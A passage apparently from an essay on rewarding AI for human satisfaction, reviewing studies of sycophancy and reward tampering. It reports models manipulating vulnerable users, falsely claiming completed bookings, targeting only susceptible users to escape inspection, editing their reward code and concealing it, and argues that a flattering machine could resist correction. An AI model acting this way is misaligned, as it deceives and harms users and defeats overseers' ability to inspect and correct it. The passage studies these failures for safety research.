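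The models reliably learned to manipulate users who responded well to manipulation. The AI therapist told Pedro, an invented recovering addict, that he needed a small hit of methamphetamine to get through the week. The booking assistant learned to claim it had made bookings when it had not. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise those users and manipulate only them, so an inspector who tried the model as an ordinary user would have seen nothing wrong. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad answers, helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

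These users were simulated, and may have been easier to please with bad advice than human addicts. But in a 2025 preprint, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that real people also reward flattery. They reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

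That result is a problem for any scheme that rewards satisfaction, since the participants were more satisfied with the advice that was worse for their relationships. Hibbard would object, fairly, that a thumbs-up measures immediate pleasure, whereas by 2005 he wanted to reward long-term life satisfaction. Someone who loses a friend after bad advice may well be unhappy about it a year later, and a machine with a high discount factor would take that into account.

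Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tested a modest version of this idea in 2025, using an assistant that helps people choose what to buy. When customers rated it straight after the conversation, the assistant learned to mislead them about the products. When they rated it after seeing a simulation of what they had bought, it misled them less and helped them more. This supports both Hibbard's emphasis on the long term and Silver and Sutton's preference for judging actions by their results rather than in advance. But customers can easily see that a television lacks a promised feature, whereas people who never learn that they were wrong about a quarrel, or who come to enjoy being flattered, will not report a problem however late they are asked.

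Another approach is to reward good conduct directly instead of satisfaction. OpenAI researchers reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations also improved a model's behaviour in other areas. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open tools. They trained the small model GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, or about 51,000 answers. It improved in subjects outside its training and resisted prompts that told it to play a bad character. They got much weaker results from other models, and suspect that their training data was not good enough and that newer models had less room to improve. A model that seeks reward would probably do well in such tests too, so better scores do not prove that a model values honesty.

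### From chatbots to Hibbard's machine

Hibbard's machine differs from all these systems in ways that could make it safer or more dangerous. A language model usually runs without its grader once training ends. Alexander notes that developers of reward-trained models often publish only the finished network, which can no longer receive rewards. If such a model seeks approval, it is acting on a guess about a grader that may not exist. Hibbard's machine would keep its recogniser of happiness, which could continue to correct bad habits, but the machine would also always have a reward signal to tamper with.

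Some evidence suggests that a model that learns to flatter can go on to tamper with its own reward. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks in which it could cheat, first by agreeing with a user's political views and eventually by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then gave it a task it had never practised, in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in seven of these it also tried to hide the change. A model trained only to be helpful never did so in 100,000 attempts.

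A rate of about one in 700 is low, and the researchers had deliberately made cheating easy. But the model had stumbled on tampering without extended planning, whereas Hibbard's machine would use its model of the world to search for ways to get more reward. Experiments on today's models can show which faults a reward for human satisfaction tends to produce, but they are a poor guide to how often a machine that searches for chances to tamper would find one.

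These experiments also can't show that people would be able to correct the faults. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days, and the model did nothing to prevent it. But Hibbard expected his machine to refuse any change that would leave people less happy by its own measure. A machine that had learned to flatter its users would have received excellent ratings, which would have given it a reason to resist correction.
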